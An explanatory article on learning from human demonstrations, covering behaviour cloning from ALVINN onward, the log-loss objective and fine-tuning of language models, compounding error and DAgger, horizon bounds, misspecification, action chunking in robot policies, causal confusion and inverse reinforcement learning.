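# Learning from human demonstrations: how AI systems are trained to copy human decisions

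## What is learning from human demonstrations?

Learning from human demonstrations means training an AI system on records of what people did. Each record pairs a situation with the action a person took in it, and training adjusts the system until it tends to take the same action in similar situations. The field is also called imitation learning, learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games, and the large language models behind chatbots usually go through a stage of it before release.

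The appeal of learning from demonstrations is mostly practical. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that in many tasks, such as getting a robot to grasp an object, showing the behaviour is easier than writing a formula to score it. Most drivers could not write a formula for good driving, but they can record themselves driving for an hour. Copying also avoids a long period of trial and error, which would cause crashes if the system were learning to drive a car.

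### From a driver to a policy

Suppose a car has a camera behind the windscreen and a sensor on the steering column. Several times a second, a computer stores the camera image together with the angle of the wheel. The image is the situation (many papers prefer "state" or "observation"), the angle is the action, and the stored record is a demonstration. The person at the wheel is the demonstrator. Much of the literature uses "expert" instead, which implies skill that the demonstrator may not have. Foster and colleagues define the problem for an arbitrary demonstrator and do not assume that the demonstrator does the task well.

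Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. The policy is usually written as π, and π(action | situation) is the probability of that action in that situation. If seven in ten drivers went left at a fork in the road and three went right, a faithful copy should give left a probability of 0.7 and right a probability of 0.3. A rule that averaged their steering angles would instead aim the car between the two roads.

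Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from the records. It treats them as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the policy learns to predict the angle from the image. Imitation learning is the broader term for any method that trains a policy from demonstrations without a score for how well the policy does.

The best-known early case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The first version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), trained on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, each labelled with the correct curvature. Learning from a human driver was still only a plan. The drawn scenes were a weak substitute because they took about six hours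 of computing to generate, and a network trained on gentle curves did badly when the real road bent sharply.

Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), described the version that learned from a person. The camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, fed five internal units, which fed thirty outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 5,000 connections. While someone drove at about 4 miles per hour, the computer took each image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the target, and changed the weights to bring the output closer to the target. After five minutes of this training, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

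Training on a human's driving caused two problems. People keep to the middle of the road, so the recording held no examples of getting back to it after a drift. And a long straight stretch filled the training set with nearly identical images, after which the network would lose what it had learned about bends and steer straight ahead. To supply the missing situations, Pomerleau used software to shift every image sideways and make 14 more, as if the van had strayed by up to 1.75 metres, and to work out the steering correction for each. The program also kept a pool of 200 scenes and threw out mainly those that the network already handled well. The missing recoveries are an early example of a general weakness of copying, which is that small errors can carry a policy into situations that no demonstrator visited.

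Deciding what situation a person was responding to can also take some judgement. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a set route, leaving a log of about 90,000 events. Pilots respond to something that happened a second or more earlier, so the logging program paired each action with the state of the aircraft some moments before it. Because pilots also fly differently, with one holding altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, the experimenters built a separate autopilot from each person's data. The result was a set of "situation-action rules", often long and hard to understand. Bain and Sammut print the rules for a left turn only in a heavily simplified form. A short rule for take-off is roughly to pull back hard on the stick if the aircraft is moving and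 its nose is at 4 degrees or lower. The rules worked, but they did not include what the pilot was trying to achieve.

### The training objective

Behaviour cloning today mostly minimises a single quantity, the log loss:

loss = − Σ log π(action | situation)

The sum is over all recorded decisions, and the logarithm is natural. A decision adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave the recorded action probability 1. It adds 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 4.6 at probability 0.01, and the amount grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

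The simplest score that Foster and colleagues consider counts the decisions on which the policy and the demonstrator differ. Under that count, a policy that gave the recorded action probability 0.4 can score no better than one that gave it 0.01, if both gave some other action the highest probability. The log loss gives the first policy a better score. It also handles the fork correctly, because over many drivers the sum is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the proportions of drivers who went left and right.

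The same formula works when the actions are words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a demonstration with a question about how to reply to a professor asking about a late assignment. The recorded answer recommends a polite apology and a reasonable explanation. Suppose that answer is shortened to "Apologise and explain", and the model gives probability 0.5 to "Apologise" as the first word, 0.2 to "and" after "Apologise", and 0.1 to "explain" after "Apologise and". The three terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and the loss is their sum, about 4.6. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same information in another form. The product, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, is 0.01, so the model would produce this exact answer about once in a hundred tries. The second and third probabilities depend on the person's earlier words, even if the model would have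 written different ones.

A training step then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target at each position as probability 1 for the recorded word and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The model gives each candidate word a score, and the loss pushes up the recorded word's score in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1, which is 0.5 for "Apologise", 0.8 for "and" and 0.9 for "explain". It pushes down every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the loss. If repeated steps raised the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss would be 3.3 and the model would produce the answer about once in 28 tries.

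All of the model's answers depend on the same weights, so a training step on one example also changes its answers to others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the size of this side effect as depending on how similar the gradients for the two inputs are, which roughly means how much training on each would change the same weights in the same direction. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) derives that, for factual questions, an update that teaches the model one fact also moves its answers about similar subjects towards the same answer. This is how a model that learned to apologise to a professor may come to apologise to a landlord, or to apologise when no apology is due.

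The all-or-nothing target treats every wrong word the same, so "Apologise and elaborate" gets no more credit than "Apologise and giraffe" when the demonstrator chose a different word. ALVINN's target was highest at the driver's steering direction and fell gradually on both sides, so a near miss counted as nearly right. This was easy to do because steering directions have a natural order, which words lack.

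### Fine-tuning and pretraining as imitation

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is behaviour cloning applied to a language model that can already write fluent text. Its demonstrations are prompts with example responses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the language model as the policy, which matches the driving case exactly. A 300-token response is therefore a run of 300 decisions. The number of successive decisions in a task is called its horizon, written H, and it matters a good deal for how well copying works.

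Zeng and colleagues note that the demonstrator is sometimes a large, well-aligned model, which writes the example responses in place of a person. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The demonstrated actions can also be movements instead of words. Many recent robot policies take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. Some of them encode the movements as tokens and train with the same log loss. Others start from a noisy version of the demonstrated movement and learn to predict the noise, using squared error instead of log loss, as *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) explains. Both methods train the policy to reproduce what the demonstrator did.

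Before fine-tuning, a model is pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Zeng and colleagues use the same negative log-likelihood as above for pretraining, but sum it over the whole document, whereas fine-tuning scores the response given the prompt. Pretraining is therefore also imitation of people, but a looser kind, because hardly any of the writers meant to show a machine how to do something. The model learns to copy recipes, forum quarrels and fraudulent emails alike. After pretraining alone, it may well follow a question with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. It also lacks much of each writer's situation, since it has the preceding words but not what the writer saw, knew or wanted.

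Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". Sutton meant this as a criticism, because a record of what someone did gives no standard for judging whether it was the right thing to do. Patel accepted the description but replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point from which it can learn by experience.

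### Rewards and other human signals

The standard Sutton had in mind is a reward, a number that scores what happened, such as +1 for a solved puzzle or −10 for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives rewards, and changes so that actions leading to a high total become more probable. Nobody supplies the correct action, so the policy has to find it by trying. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of this process in which all the actions come from a fixed record and each gets the same score of 1.

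People can give an AI system examples of good behaviour, judgements of behaviour, or something in between. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts these signals along nine dimensions, including whether the person is instructing or evaluating and whether the signal concerns something the system actually did. The first four rows below follow the definitions in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). The last row gives the source of verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program computes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists these rewards among recent extensions.

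| Signal | What the person must be able to do | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Do the task, with equipment that records it | Situations paired with actions to copy |
| Correction | Find the fault in an attempt and show something better | The attempt together with its improved version |
| Comparison | Tell which of two attempts is better | An order between the two, which may both be poor |
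| Rating | Place one attempt on a scale, say 1 to 10, and keep the scale steady | One number for the attempt |
| Test | Define success precisely enough for a program to check it | A score, often just pass or fail, for each new attempt |

Demonstrations require the most from people in one respect, because the person must be able to do the task. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes that they also generally need an interface built for the particular task. A steering wheel works for driving, but a robot hand with five fingers needs a specialized interface. Comparing is often much easier. Liu and colleagues note that choosing the better of two written answers takes less effort than writing an ideal one. A test takes a different kind of effort, all of it in advance, and can then be used to mark any number of attempts without further human help.

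Corrections, comparisons and ratings are usually about something the model did, while a demonstration shows what someone else did, perhaps in a situation the model would never reach or using a method it could not follow. Researchers call data on-policy when the model being trained produced it and off-policy when it came from any other source, so human demonstrations are off-policy.

Demonstrations can also be used to train a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues did this by turning demonstrations into comparisons, treating each one as better than a stretch of random behaviour. They assume that the demonstrator acts optimally by the demonstrator's own standards, which plain copying does not require. A driver who was tired, in a hurry or not very good would violate this assumption.

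## Why do small copying errors grow over a task, and when do they not?

A small steering error can carry a driving policy into a situation missing from its training data, where it is more likely to make another error. Researchers call this compounding error. It happens because the policy's output affects what it must react to next. Most prediction problems don't have this feedback. A spam filter that misjudges one email, for example, doesn't affect which email arrives next. Pomerleau's shifted images were an early remedy for compounding error, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how severe it can get.

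### How one slip becomes a quadratic loss

Suppose a policy performs a 100-step task and picks the wrong action 1% of the time in situations the demonstrator visited. If it can recover from each mistake immediately, each mistake spoils only one step, and the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. If a mistake instead ruins that step and every later one, as when a car leaves the road, step t goes well only if all t choices so far were right, which has probability 0.99^t. Summing 1 − 0.99^t over the 100 steps gives an expected loss of about 37 steps.

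For any error rate ε and horizon H, the first slip falls on a particular step with probability at most ε, and a slip at step t spoils at most the H − t + 1 steps that remain. The expected loss is therefore at most

ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

which never exceeds εH². This is the quadratic worst case of Ross and Bagnell: if each step costs between 0 and 1, the copy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εH². At 1% over 100 steps the bound comes to 100, which is the whole task, so it rules nothing out. The quadratic growth is easier to see at an error rate of 0.1%. If slips are fatal, a 100-step task then loses about 4.9 steps and a 200-step task about 18.8, nearly four times as many for twice the length. With instant repair the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

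Copying errors can grow even when the system can recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Kääriäinen in which each output in a sequence depends on the one before, so an error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. A 1% error rate over 100 outputs would then produce about 29 mistakes on average, compared with one for a predictor that always saw the correct previous output.

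### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Recording more of the same demonstrations does little about this, since a competent demonstrator keeps out of trouble in all of them. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting data where the learner goes wrong. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
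2. Let that policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The learner stays in control during step 2, so the expert's answers change the training data but not the run. In one variant, the expert takes over for some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy reaches situations that a better one would never reach. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models by having a stronger model score the text that a weaker one writes.

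Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear rule that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering value five times a second, and a person supplied the correct steering. Training on more of the person's own laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

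In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy would run Mario up against an obstacle and get stuck, because no demonstration began from that position. DAgger added those positions to the training data, along with the actions the planner would take to get out of them.

How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes can be undone, a property known as recoverability. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then finishes the task. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest extra cost this can cause, compared with the expert acting throughout. They prove that a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself has a total extra cost of at most uHε. If the expert can always recover in 3 extra steps, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 steps.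 If a robot drops and breaks a glass, the expert cannot undo the mistake, so u may be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic in H again.

DAgger also needs an expert who is available in every round, and the number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to uH. The ε in the bound is harder to keep small, because the policy has to act correctly in the unusual situations it gets into as well as in the expert's ordinary ones.

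*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that on some problems no algorithm, behaviour cloning or otherwise, can avoid the quadratic penalty, even if the expert always acts the same way and the learner can ask the expert questions as it goes. In a situation it never saw in training, the learner has to guess, because it knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action would lead. The theorem holds "without additional assumptions", and later work has mostly been about which assumptions are reasonable to add.

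### Counting slips per run instead of per step

Foster and colleagues added two assumptions that fit modern neural networks. The first is that the policies the learner can choose from include the demonstrator's own. The second is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model uses the same weights for each token. Under these assumptions, they showed that behaviour cloning with the log loss has no quadratic penalty when the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning they always do the same thing in the same situation.

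A simplified case with a finite number of policies shows why. Consider a bad policy that would disagree with the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction p of complete runs. The chance that it agrees with all of n recorded runs from start to finish is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If Π contains |Π| policies, the chance that any policy this bad fits all the data is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

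p = ln(|Π| / 0.05) / n

With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, p is about 1.7%. So, with 95% confidence, any policy that fits the data will complete at least 98.3% of runs without a slip. This bound doesn't depend on the run length H, so it is the same for runs of 10 steps or 10,000.

The older argument had an extra factor of H because it worked from the error per step, ε. It bounded ε by roughly log|Π|/n, then allowed for the slips being spread so thinly that up to a fraction Hε of the runs contained one. Using the log loss avoids the per-step bound because its sum over a run depends only on the probability of the whole run.

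If a run can earn at most R in total reward, a slip can lose at most R, and the expected shortfall is of order R log|Π|/n. The table shows how the bounds of Foster and colleagues grow with the horizon when the number of demonstrations is fixed.

| Method, for a deterministic expert | Reward of up to 1 at every step (R = H) | Reward of up to 1 for the whole task (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, bounded through the error per step | H² | H |
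| Log loss, same parameters at every step | H | No growth |
| Log loss, separate parameters for each step | H² | H |

The last row has an extra factor of H because a learner with separate parameters for each step has H policies to learn, which makes log|Π| about H times as large. This makes the result consistent with the earlier impossibility proof, in which the learner must learn separately what to do in each situation at each step. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, questioning the expert as DAgger does cannot improve on training with the log loss. In their experiments in two simulated environments, one of them an Atari game, performance did not get worse as the horizon grew.

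This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which takes the error rate per step as given. A policy that slips on 1% of its steps can still lose 37 steps of a 100-step task. Foster and colleagues asked what error rate training will reach, and found that it falls as runs get longer. This is partly because n counts whole demonstrations, and a longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from.

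For experts whose behaviour varies, the guarantee is weaker. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it for text, with a shortfall in quality at most of order √(log|Π|/n). Halving this bound takes four times as many demonstrations. The horizon still does not appear in the formula, yet language models and robots drift in practice, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions often fails.

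### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

The most doubtful assumption is that the learner could, with the right parameters, behave exactly like the demonstrator. When no parameters allow this, researchers call the problem misspecified. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that the resulting error depends only on the expert and on the set of policies the learner can represent, so neither a better algorithm nor more computing can remove it. Rohatgi and colleagues found that training can also multiply this error by the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

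Suppose a demonstrator writes letters of 100 words, 99% of them entirely in English and 1% entirely in French. The learner has no memory of earlier words, so it must use French with the same probability for every word. Assume it makes no other errors. Never using French would be right for 99% of the letters, but the log loss is infinite for a policy that gives a recorded word probability zero. The loss is smallest when the policy uses French for 1% of words, matching the data, and then only 37% of its letters are entirely in English. Nearly all the others mix the two languages, which the demonstrator never did.

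Rohatgi and colleagues measure the mismatch between whole runs with the squared Hellinger distance, which on their scale is 0 for identical behaviour and 2 for behaviour with nothing in common. In the letter example, it is about 0.01 for the policy that never uses French and about 0.8 for the one that the log loss selects. They also prove a general result. Even when the best available policy is at a squared distance of ε², training on the log loss can pick one at a squared distance of order ε²H, until the mismatch nears its maximum.

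They then asked whether a different method could avoid the factor of H. A known statistical estimator can, so the demonstrations contain enough information, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Any loss that adds up a separate score for each step incurs a factor of order H in the worst case, including the losses used in DAgger-style methods. They show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better, even for a much simplified language model with fixed features. With only two possible tokens, extra computing can reduce the factor from H to H/K for any constant K.

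Misspecification is common. A model of limited size cannot represent everything people have written on the internet, and a small model trained on a large one's outputs may be unable to match them. Often the demonstrator also has information that the learner lacks. For example, a driver may hear a siren that the camera does not record, or remember a cyclist who is now hidden behind a van.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure such missing information as the probability, at each step, that the learner's best guess about the true state is wrong, given everything it has observed. Twice the sum of these probabilities over the task is an upper limit on how much the expert's runs can differ from those of a well-informed imitator. If that probability is 0.1% at every step, the limit for a 100-step task is 0.2, on a scale where 1 means completely different. In tests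 with simulated walking robots, imitation did worse relative to reinforcement learning as the experimenters added more random noise to the motors. Training the expert under extra noise could make it easier to copy.

### Actions that are never exactly right

A steering angle or a motor command can take any value in a range, so a learner will practically never produce exactly the expert's number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case. From n examples of a smooth curve between 0 and 1, a learner can estimate the curve to within about 1/n, but the expected share of points where it matches exactly is zero. The argument about runs without a single slip therefore does not apply, because every step contains a small slip. The learner's performance depends instead on whether these slips die away or grow over the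 task.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small copying errors can grow exponentially even in a system that is stable both by itself and with the expert in control, meaning that the effect of a push shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In their construction, the error measured on the expert's own runs is small and shrinks with more demonstrations. When the policy runs by itself, the error is larger by a factor of at least about 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is 131 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200.

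The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. In a simplified, one-dimensional version, two carts each halve their distance from a centre line at every step without any steering. A positive steering command pushes cart A to the right and cart B to the left. Cart A's expert steers by −0.6 times the distance, which leaves 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 of the distance after one step. On cart B, the same rule leaves 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 of the distance, so the cart moves 10% further out at each step, and an error of 1 centimetre grows to 117 centimetres after 50 steps. If both experts stay exactly on the line while someone records them, nobody can tell from the recording which cart it came from.

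Leaving the steering alone would be safe on either cart. But in the full construction, which has more dimensions, a policy that did nothing would fail to match the demonstrated actions. The learner has to react in order to copy, and any reaction it picks destabilises one of the two systems. The result applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including those that first infer a reward from them.

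However, the construction works only if the learned policy responds smoothly, depends only on the current state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise, can vary their randomness from state to state, and they did better than plain behaviour cloning in a simulation of the hard example. Predicting several actions at a time helped further. The example is unusual, though, in that sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy in the same simulation.

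Simchowitz and colleagues show that even simple behaviour cloning keeps the growth of errors under control if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording can provide this spread. The disturbances knock the system slightly off course, and the expert's responses show how to recover. This has much the same effect as DAgger, without repeated rounds of questions to the expert, and on a simulated running robot it performed about as well as the more elaborate methods. Without such extra data, every algorithm fails in the worst case when the system is unstable.

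### Why robots predict several actions at once

Most current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a run of future actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before taking another. At 20 actions a second, a robot that carries out a full chunk of 10 acts for half a second without using its camera. This slows its reaction to its own mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without the policy's help, because a bad policy then has fewer chances to feed its errors back into the system. Many robot arms meet this condition because they have a low-level controller that moves the arm to whatever position the policy specifies.

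Researchers have also suggested that chunking works because chunks reproduce the smooth, connected movements of a human demonstrator, because fewer decisions mean a shorter horizon, or because predicting further ahead teaches the network better internal features. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested all three explanations in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* Their main test used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

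The researchers compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the camera saw several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one and doesn't link its successive actions. It succeeded in 94.0% of attempts on Libero-90, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for a policy that chose one action at a time from the current image. So the improvement can't require linked actions or fewer decisions. The results also gave little support to the idea that chunking helps by teaching the policy better features. Training on chunks did improve a policy that carried out only the first action of each chunk, but it had no meaningful advantage over training a delayed policy directly.

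Predicting actions from old images works partly because of how people behave. Lazzati and colleagues found that the image from 10 steps earlier, half a second in these recordings, predicted a person's action better than the current one. Bain and Sammut's flight recorder paired actions with earlier states for a similar reason. People also pause during tasks. In one that involves opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped for several steps once the gripper reached the handle. The image doesn't change during the pause, so a policy given only the current image cannot predict when the pause should end. At each step it assigns some probability to waiting and some to moving. An image from before the pause, with the gripper still approaching, gives a better indication of how much waiting remains.

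But chunking did not generally help most on the tasks where the demonstrators depended most on the past, so its benefit had to have another cause. Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunking helps by reducing compounding error. An earlier image comes from a point where the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data. They prove that in smooth, deterministic systems the error of a policy using the current state can grow like 2^H, while for a chunk or a delay of k steps the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k). With H = 100 and k = 10, these factors are about 10^30 and 10^10. Both are unrealistically large, but the same bound applies to delays and chunks, which again suggests that the number of decisions is not what matters.

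Delays did not work as well on Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts with the best chunk length or delay for each task.

| Task | Current image, one action | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunking policies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
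| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to what they call implicit ensembling. An ensemble is a group of predictors that do better together than a typical member does alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. A network trained on chunks of 20 learns to predict each action from the current image, from the image one step earlier, and so on up to 19 steps earlier. It contains 20 predictors, and carrying out a chunk uses several of them in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one. To test this explanation, they picked a random delay at each step, which closed most of the gap. Combining several separately trained networks did better still.

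The comparison with ordinary ensembles is imperfect, because averaging the predictions, as ensembles usually do, gave only 42.2% on Tool Hang, worse than a single fixed delay. Switching between predictors seems to matter, but the experiments do not show why. In three tasks on a real robot arm, random delays again matched or beat chunking. All these tests ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could no longer match chunking, perhaps because people do not revise their movements that often, so successive actions are part of the same movement.

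Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on the demonstrator's memory. They trained policies on automated experts, some of which used only the current state while others also used the past. When the expert used only the current state, policies generally did best with a new observation after every action. Executing long chunks of actions without a new observation helped mainly when the expert used the past and the policy saw only the last two images. On a furniture assembly task, reducing compounding error with a variant of DAgger changed the best chunk length much less than changing the type of expert did. Chunks stopped helping once the policy could see a long enough history.

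Lazzati and colleagues found that policies that use a long history usually perform very poorly, which they attribute to the amount of data needed to learn from so many possible histories. Their tasks had 50 demonstrations each, while Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues used at least 200, so the two findings may be compatible. The results on Tool Hang are harder to reconcile, because Zhang and colleagues saw a benefit from chunks even with an expert that used only the current state. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the cause was too little training data or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time.

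## Can a machine recover a person's goal from what the person does?

A recording of a driver braking includes the camera image and the pedal position, but not the reason for braking. Behaviour cloning needs only something in the image that predicts the pedal position, which may be a pedestrian ahead or a side effect of braking itself. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what the driver wants and then planning how to achieve it. These methods require an assumption about how people act on their goals, and observing people's actions cannot fully confirm it.

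### When more information makes the copy worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies trained on the same recordings. The first gets an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, a mistake researchers call causal confusion.

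Suppose the recording has ten images a second for ten minutes, or 6,000 images, and the driver brakes 20 times for two seconds each. The light in each image shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong only in the 40 images where the driver starts or stops braking, and right in the other 99.3%. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, and the policy brakes only if the light is on. The light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes.

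De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input. In the video game Pong, this was a small symbol on the screen. The policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy given the symbol was better at predicting demonstrations kept out of training but scored lower when it played. The usual check on held-out data can therefore favour the worse policy.

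A record of recent movement can also reveal the previous action. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. When driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the spread in the collision figures was nearly as large as the figures themselves. Robot policies with a long history often do badly. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, but the driving experiment suggests that copying the previous action is another reason. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls policies that simply repeat the last action copycats.

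One way to find the true cause of an action is to intervene. If someone switched on the brake light by hand and the driver didn't brake, the light could not be the reason the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues used this idea to build a method. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs blanked out, so that it learned a policy for every possible set of causes. They then either asked the expert about situations where these policies disagreed or ran the policies and compared their total rewards. On two simple control tasks, running the policies identified the right inputs within tens of runs. But running them this way requires a reward, which imitation learning is supposed to do without. Asking the expert did not help in the Atari games. The researchers had also added the misleading clues themselves.

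Causal confusion still affects current robot policies. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and others that barely respond to changes in the instruction's wording. Each case has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of asking an expert online, as DAgger does. Some researchers see causal confusion as another result of the policy reaching unfamiliar situations, rather than as a separate problem. DAgger makes sense on either view, because an expert who sees a pedestrian ahead will answer "brake" even when the brake light is off.

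### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

Covering the dashboard helps because the driver wasn't using the light. If the learner cannot see or hear something the driver does use, copying may be impossible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a driver who can hear car horns and a learner that has only visual data. In one version, the learner can reproduce the driver's decisions exactly by combining three things it sees. In another, its policy can use only two of them, and every policy gets an average reward of 0.5, while the driver gets 1.

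*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether imitation is possible when the learner and the demonstrator sense different things. The test uses a diagram of which variables influence which, and it succeeds exactly when imitation is possible from the diagram and the demonstrations. If it fails, numerical details of the demonstrator's behaviour can sometimes still make imitation possible. Someone has to supply the diagram, which is hard when the input is a camera image.

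A learner can sometimes discover the missing fact while acting. A driver who has heard an ice warning takes the first bend slowly, while a learner that hasn't heard it may skid there and slow down for the second. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that a learner that uses its history can match the expert's average performance in the long run, if the history reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. The learner has to act for itself during training, as in DAgger. Methods that use only recordings struggle because the clearest sign of ice in a recording is that the driver has already slowed down. When the learner is driving, it chose its own earlier speed, so that speed isn't evidence of ice.

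Other hidden influences are invisible to the demonstrator too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats these as noise that affects both the situation and the action. For example, a worn steering column that pulls to the left moves the car left and also shifts the recorded steering angle left. A learner might infer that drivers near the left kerb like to steer towards it.

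Hidden facts can also be more or less common when the system is used than they were in the recordings. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, if the right behaviour depends on a hidden fact whose frequency has changed, demonstrations alone cannot determine the right policy. In one of its tests, a caregiver policy trained on demonstrations of dressing people did poorly for this reason.

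### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does and transfers better to new situations. For example, repeating a recorded path down a highway would not work because the traffic is different each time, but the goal of avoiding collisions applies in any traffic.

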